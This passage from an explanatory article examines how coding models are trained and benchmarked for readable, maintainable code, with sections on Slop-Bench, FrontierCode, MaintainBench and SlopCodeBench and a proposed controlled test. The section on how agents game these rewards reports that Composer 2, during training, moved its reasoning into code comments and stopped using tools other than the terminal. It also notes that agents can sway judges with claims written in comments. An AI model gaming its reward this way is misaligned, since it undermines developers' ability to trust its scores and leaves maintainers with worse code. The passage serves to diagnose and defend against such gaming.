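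These changes make a quality reward safer to use, but they don't show that it improved the code. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark of real programming tasks, up from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. The benchmark measures accuracy, and the gain includes the effects of further training on code as well as reinforcement learning. Cursor has a separate evaluation that uses rubrics to judge "the quality of both code and comments", but it hasn't published the scores. Scores for Composer 2 and for a version trained without the style rewards would be useful.

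### Lumen Outpost and Slop-Bench

Cosine, another company that makes coding agents, does publish a quality score. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes how it trained Lumen Outpost to write less "slop", its word for working code that makes a project harder to maintain. Starting from Kimi K2.6, it used reinforcement learning with penalties for four things:

- needless complexity, such as deep nesting
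- duplicating code that the project already has
- unused variables, imports or logic
- departing from the project's conventions

Cosine also rewarded small patches and the reuse of existing code. It graded edits in the context of the surrounding code, so its grader could in principle have detected a second version of `longest_run`. The final reward combined this grade with a check that the code worked, though Cosine doesn't give the formula or weights.

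The penalties cover a good deal of maintainability and some readability, since deep nesting is hard to follow and consistent conventions help people who know the project. The list doesn't include descriptive names, except perhaps as part of a project's conventions.

Cosine reports a gain of 5.6 percentage points over Kimi K2.6 on Slop-Bench, a benchmark it built and uses internally. According to Cosine's *Lumen Outpost Benchmark Report* (2026), Slop-Bench covers maintainability, fit with the existing code and low complexity. Its parts include a language model's judgment of quality, a measure of how well the code matches the project's style, and a measure of documentation and comments. The report's table also includes Niche-Bench, Cosine's test of whether models can solve tasks in less common programming languages within three attempts.

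| Model | Slop-Bench | Niche-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Lumen Outpost | 25.4% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 47.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 19.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 44.9% |

The higher score relative to Kimi K2.6 is probably real, but it is weak evidence that the code became easier to maintain, because the benchmark measures much the same qualities that Cosine rewarded in training. That overlap is reasonable for checking whether the training worked as intended, but the benchmark may well miss any problems that the reward missed. Cosine doesn't say whether the same model judged the code in training and in the benchmark. It also doesn't report ratings by programmers or explain how it combines the parts of Slop-Bench into one percentage.

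The comparison also lacks a suitable control. Cosine's *Introducing Lumen Outpost* says the company trained the model for code quality, better behavior as a collaborator and less common languages. Any of these could have affected the Slop-Bench score. For example, training the agent to leave unrelated files alone would probably make its patches smaller and cleaner, even without a penalty for slop. Lumen Outpost also got better at solving tasks, and its gain on Niche-Bench happens to be 5.6 points too. If Slop-Bench gives any credit for working code, that improvement could account for some of the Slop-Bench gain. Training a second copy of Kimi K2.6 in the same way but without the quality reward would show how much the reward contributed.

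One result suggests that rewards for clean code may not suit every language. Lumen Outpost improved overall on Niche-Bench, but its score on COBOL, an old language still common in banking, fell from 70.8% to 68.8%. Cosine thinks that training for modern ideas of well-structured code may have penalized COBOL's different style. The two-point drop could also be chance, but the explanation is plausible because a grader that learned good style mostly from Python could easily score normal COBOL as bad code.

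### How agents game these rewards

Cursor reports that, during training, Composer 2 began writing long passages of its reasoning in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such unwanted habits and added rewards to discourage them when necessary.

Cursor doesn't explain why the comments appeared. Its penalty for long runs, which counted the model's private reasoning, may be the cause. If the penalty was higher for reasoning tokens than for tokens in an edit, the model could have reduced it by reasoning in comments instead. A quality reward might have encouraged these comments if its judge favored thorough ones, as GPT-3.5 did when grading CodeUltraFeedback. A programmer reading the code later would have to read through the model's abandoned ideas to find out what the code does.

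Developers can make graders harder to fool by limiting the graders' input. Raghavendra and colleagues gave their judge the final patch but not the agent's reasoning or record of actions, because earlier research had found that an agent's reasoning could unduly sway a judge. An agent therefore can't raise its score by describing its work as careful or well tested in its reasoning, but it can still make these claims in code comments, which are part of the patch. For a readability reward, a developer could have the judge grade each patch with and without its comments, and inspect any patch whose two scores differ greatly.

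Specific criteria also help. Raghavendra and colleagues required each criterion to cover one thing and name the code involved. GPT-5 graded 100 of Claude's criteria five times each, and its verdict changed on 2% of them, compared with 9% for criteria written by the weaker Qwen3-32B. Consistent grading makes an agent less likely to earn a reward by luck. Specific criteria are also harder to satisfy with words alone. A comment might persuade a judge that "the code is clear", but it can't easily persuade the judge that the code calls `longest_run` when it doesn't.

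Human testers can look for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes adversarial testing, calibration and manual review of the rubrics for its FrontierCode benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode*. The same checks would be useful for a training reward, though the agent may find weaknesses that the testers missed, because it makes far more attempts. Developers would therefore need to keep reading samples of the agent's code during training, especially when its quality score rises quickly.

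## Testing whether a trained model writes more readable code

None of the training studies covered so far had programmers modify code from models with and without readability training. Because that experiment is expensive, it makes sense to run cheaper checks first and stop if the apparent gain disappears.

### The steps of the test

| Step | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Train two copies of a model that differ only in the readability signal | Crediting the signal with the effects of other training |
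| Compare only answers that pass the same tests | Mistaking working code for readable code |
| Use a judge from another model family | Mistaking agreement with the training judge for better code |
| Repeat the comparison with comments removed and lengths matched | Mistaking extra comments or a change in length for clearer code |
| Have programmers compare the answers blind | Trusting a preference that only language models have |
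| Give people or agents a later change to make | Assuming that code people like is easier to work with |

Both copies should start from the same model and train on the same tasks for the same number of steps. With GRPO, one copy gets only the test reward and the other also gets the readability score. With DPO, the control copy can train on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected labels shuffled, so that it gets the same code but no information about which version is more readable. Training is partly random, so two runs with identical settings will produce slightly different models. Several runs of each kind would show whether the difference between the copies is larger than the difference between repeat runs.

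A useful third entry in the comparison is the control copy with an instruction to write readable code. If the instruction works as well as the training, the developer can skip the training.

Discarding answers that fail the tests can create a new bias. If readability training makes a model fail the harder tasks, its remaining answers will come mostly from easy tasks, where code tends to be simpler. The comparison should therefore include only tasks that both copies solved, and the developer should report both pass rates next to the result.

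The new judge should be unrelated to the training judge and to any model whose answers the copies imitated. The gain from adding DPO on CodeUltraFeedback nearly vanished when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as judge, but SFT had trained the model on GPT-4's answers, so neither judge was clearly neutral. The judge should also compare each pair in both orders, because many judges favor the answer in a particular position.

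A program can easily strip the comments and docstrings from both answers, but matching their lengths is harder. The clear rainfall function has ten lines and the cryptic one has two, so a rule that keeps only pairs of similar length would discard that pair. If a model's advantage disappears at matched lengths, the model may have learned either to pad its code or to stop cramming everything into one line. The developer would have to read some of the discarded pairs to find out which.

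Programmers should see the two answers in random order, with no description of how they differ and no quality scores. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) examines how showing people a comprehensibility metric affects their understanding of code. Programmers should answer a specific question, such as "Which would you find easier to understand?", because "Which is better?" can lead them to reward speed or extra features.

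For the last step, a programmer might receive one of the rainfall functions and have to make it return the date the dry spell began. Each programmer should get only one version of a program, chosen at random, since anyone who has changed one version knows how to do the task. The developer then records how long the change took, whether it works, and whether it broke anything that worked before (a regression). The developer should count people who give up as failures, because leaving them out would make the code they couldn't change look easier to work with than it was.

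Agents can make many more changes than people can for the same money. The same agent should edit both copies' code, or a difference in editing skill could look like a difference in the code. But an agent may have no trouble with single-letter names that slow a person down, so people should make at least some of the changes.

### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose programmers prefer the readability-trained copy's answers 55% of the time. To tell this from an even split, the number of independent comparisons needed is about

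$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2} = \frac{(1.96\times 0.5 + 0.842\times 0.497)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 780$$

Here *p₀* is 0.5 and *p₁* is 0.55. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The value 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

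The number of comparisons needed to detect a preference rises quickly as the preference gets weaker. A 60% preference takes about 190 comparisons, while a 52% preference takes about 4,900. Robeyns and Aitchison had 159 blinded comparisons, which was plenty to detect the 78.6% preference they found, but a study of that size would probably miss any preference much below 61%.

These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, but several ratings of the same task are not independent. If the trained copy uses a confusing name in its answer to the rainfall task, every programmer who rates that task sees the same name. Ten ratings of the task then give a good estimate of how programmers judge that pair of answers, but little information about how the two copies compare on other tasks.

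If *k* tasks get *m* ratings each, and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings of the same task, the ratings are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent comparisons. Suppose ten programmers rate the same 78 tasks, which gives 780 ratings. If *ρ* is 0.3, these are worth only 780/3.7, or about 211. Hiring more programmers would barely help, since even an unlimited number of them couldn't raise the total above 78/0.3, or 260. Using 780 different tasks with one rating each would solve this problem.

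Ratings from the same programmer are correlated too. Someone who dislikes comments will vote against commented code on every task, so a study needs many programmers as well as many tasks.

Timing later changes to the code takes far more work than blind comparisons. If a change takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, detecting a three-minute saving with the same power requires about 390 changes to each copy's code, or almost 400 hours of programming in total. At three minutes each, 780 blind comparisons would take 39 hours.

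### Whether readability scores predict understanding

The timed changes would be unnecessary if an easily computed score predicted how well people understand code. Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues looked for one in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2017). They had 46 participants try to understand eight snippets each, and collected 324 evaluations. Each evaluation covered how understandable the snippet seemed to the participant, how well the participant actually understood it, and how long this took.

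They later expanded the study to 444 evaluations by 63 people (50 students and 13 professional developers). They compared the results with 121 metrics of the code, its documentation and the developers. None of the metrics, including those of readability and complexity, captured understanding. Combining several metrics in one model helped somewhat, but not enough for practical use.

Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the data in a short paper at the 2018 Mining Software Repositories conference (MSR). According to *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020), they used different statistical methods and found a small but significant correlation between features of the code and how well people understood it. This is compatible with the original result, because a weak correlation can be real and still be nearly useless for deciding which of two functions a programmer will understand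 better.

The original data may also have been too limited to settle the question. The 444 evaluations covered only 50 methods, and a code metric has one value per method however many people read it. With 50 independent data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.09 for 444. More participants would have made the measurements for each method more precise, but testing whether a metric works across different kinds of code would have required more methods.

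Later work focused on cognitive complexity, which measures how tangled a program's branches and loops are. This measure barely changed in Kadam's trained models. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* compared it with comprehension time, correct answers, subjective ratings and physiological measurements. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability. A Study of Complexity Metrics* (2023) objects that the validation study found a correlation but didn't check whether other complexity metrics correlated just as well.

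Most of this research tests metrics, including ones built to imitate people's readability ratings, so the ratings themselves may still predict understanding better than the metrics do. But ratings can also mislead. The version of the clear rainfall function that misses a dry spell at the end of the list has good names and a good docstring, so a reader might rate it highly, believe the docstring and wrongly predict what the function returns. Asking the reader for the function's output would reveal this misunderstanding, which a rating of how easy the code seemed would miss.

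*Early Career Developers' Perceptions* lists several ways to test understanding, such as having people answer questions, fill in missing parts of a program, or extend existing code. For readability training, extending the code is the most useful because it is closest to what maintainers do.

### FrontierCode

A developer can also use a benchmark whose criteria come from people who had no part in the training. One example is FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026 with 150 tasks. More than 20 developers wrote the tasks for 36 open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

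The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting a patch, and non-blockers, such as style and readability. Under this gated score, a patch that fails any blocker gets zero, and any other patch gets the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Programs check whatever they can, and a language model grades readability and design against the maintainers' criteria. A developer should make sure that this grader isn't the model that supplied the training labels.

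One task shows what this adds to ordinary tests. Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning in a C++ project through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings several lines long, it used the function for the first line and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the maintainer made this a blocker because if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there.

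In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced tasks from 55% more projects, with larger changes to make and 43% more blockers. These are some of the scores on the new version and the one before it:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
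| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These scores don't isolate readability, because the gate lets a model gain a lot by failing fewer blockers even if its code is no clearer. To test readability training, a developer would have to run both copies of the model and compare them on the readability criteria alone, using only patches that cleared every blocker.

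The table also can't show which part of a model's training made the difference, because Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 come from different companies and differ in far more than any reward for readable code. The software around the model can matter too. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the models ran in several harnesses (programs that let a model search files and run commands), including Claude Code and Codex. Even the order of the models depends on the choice of tasks. SWE-2, one of Cognition's own models, came third of the eight models that Cognition compared on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0.

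Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check the criteria. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes leakage checks and any hidden requirements in the tests. For readability, the most useful addition would be how often the grading model agrees with maintainers who haven't seen its verdicts. Cognition does report 81% fewer errors than other benchmarks, but its announcement uses "errors" to mean false positives in one place and all misclassifications in another, and the figure isn't specific to readability in either case. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* includes its own runs of version 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. These runs help check Cognition's scores, but not the criteria.

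### Benchmarks that change the code later

Other benchmarks test maintainability by changing the code after a model has written it. *MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) introduced MaintainBench, which has more than 500 Python problems. One system writes a program for the original task, and a fixed model, such as GPT-4o-mini, then adapts it to a new requirement, such as an extra feature, a different interface or better error handling. Since the same model edits every program, better results after the edit probably come from the original code, so the method suits the last step of the test.

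Wang and colleagues used it to compare ways of organizing language models, not ways of training them. Their own system, also called MaintainCoder, has several agents plan, write and review each program. These are the results on one part of the benchmark when GPT-4o-mini wrote the original programs:

| System | Maintainability index (static analysis) | Passed after the change, within five attempts | Lines changed | Lines changed, relative to program |
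|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 63.3 | 35.5% | 17.0 | 140% |
| MapCoder | 67.8 | 30.5% | 19.2 | 73.8% |
| MaintainCoder | 69.5 | 50.5% | 19.0 | 29.4% |

MapCoder, an older multi-agent system, scored higher than GPT-4o-mini on the maintainability index, but its programs were harder to change successfully, so a developer relying on static analysis would have chosen the less maintainable code.

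In the last two columns, MaintainCoder's edits were much smaller as a percentage of the program but slightly larger in number of lines, so its programs must have been much longer. Wang and colleagues prefer the percentage because good restructuring often adds lines. However, a model could also lower the percentage by padding its programs with code that nobody needs to edit.

The pass rate, which rose 15 points, is more convincing. But MaintainCoder solved 48% of the original problems and GPT-4o-mini solved 44%, so some of that rise may come from starting with a correct program more often. The roughly 200 changed problems also came from only 50 originals, so they aren't 200 independent tests.

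Testing a single change may not reveal problems that build up slowly. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own code repeatedly. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints, each with a new specification. At every checkpoint, the agent gets its earlier code but not its earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files and later requires support for five more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout its first version will have a lot to rewrite.

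Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10} CC(f)\sqrt{L(f)}}{\sum_{f} CC(f)\sqrt{L(f)}}$$

*CC*(*f*) is the number of independent paths through function *f*, and *L*(*f*) is its number of lines. Suppose the weather project has a main function with 16 paths and 100 lines, plus ten small functions with 3 paths and 9 lines each. The project's erosion is 160/250, or 0.64. If an agent adds a feature by expanding the main function to 20 paths and 121 lines, erosion rises to 0.71. If it writes a separate function with 4 paths and 16 lines instead, erosion falls to 0.60.

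Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints, but no agent completed a whole problem. Newer models would probably do better. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 human-run Python projects. This comparison is rough because the human projects were existing software, not answers to the same tasks.

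Telling the models to avoid common kinds of bloat helped a lot at first. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.3 Codex improved on both measures with no change in its pass rate. The code still generally got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Readability training would have to beat results like these to be worthwhile. Slowing the decline would be a clearer sign of success than producing a tidier first version.

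Neither SlopCodeBench, MaintainBench nor FrontierCode has published a comparison of two copies of a model that differ only in readability training. SlopCodeBench comes closest, by coincidence. It includes both Composer 2, which Cursor trained with rewards for style and succinctness, and Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from:

| Model | Checkpoints passed, all tests | Checkpoints passed, core tests only | Erosion | Verbosity |
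|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.6% | 39.8% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Composer 2 | 6.1% | 52.6% | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Composer 2 solved more, but its code was no less eroded or verbose. Even if the 36 problems are the only independent units, each quality average has a standard error of about 0.03, so a large improvement would probably have been visible. The style rewards may still have helped, either by improving names or comments, which these two measures mostly ignore, or by offsetting bloat that the rest of Cursor's training would otherwise have caused.
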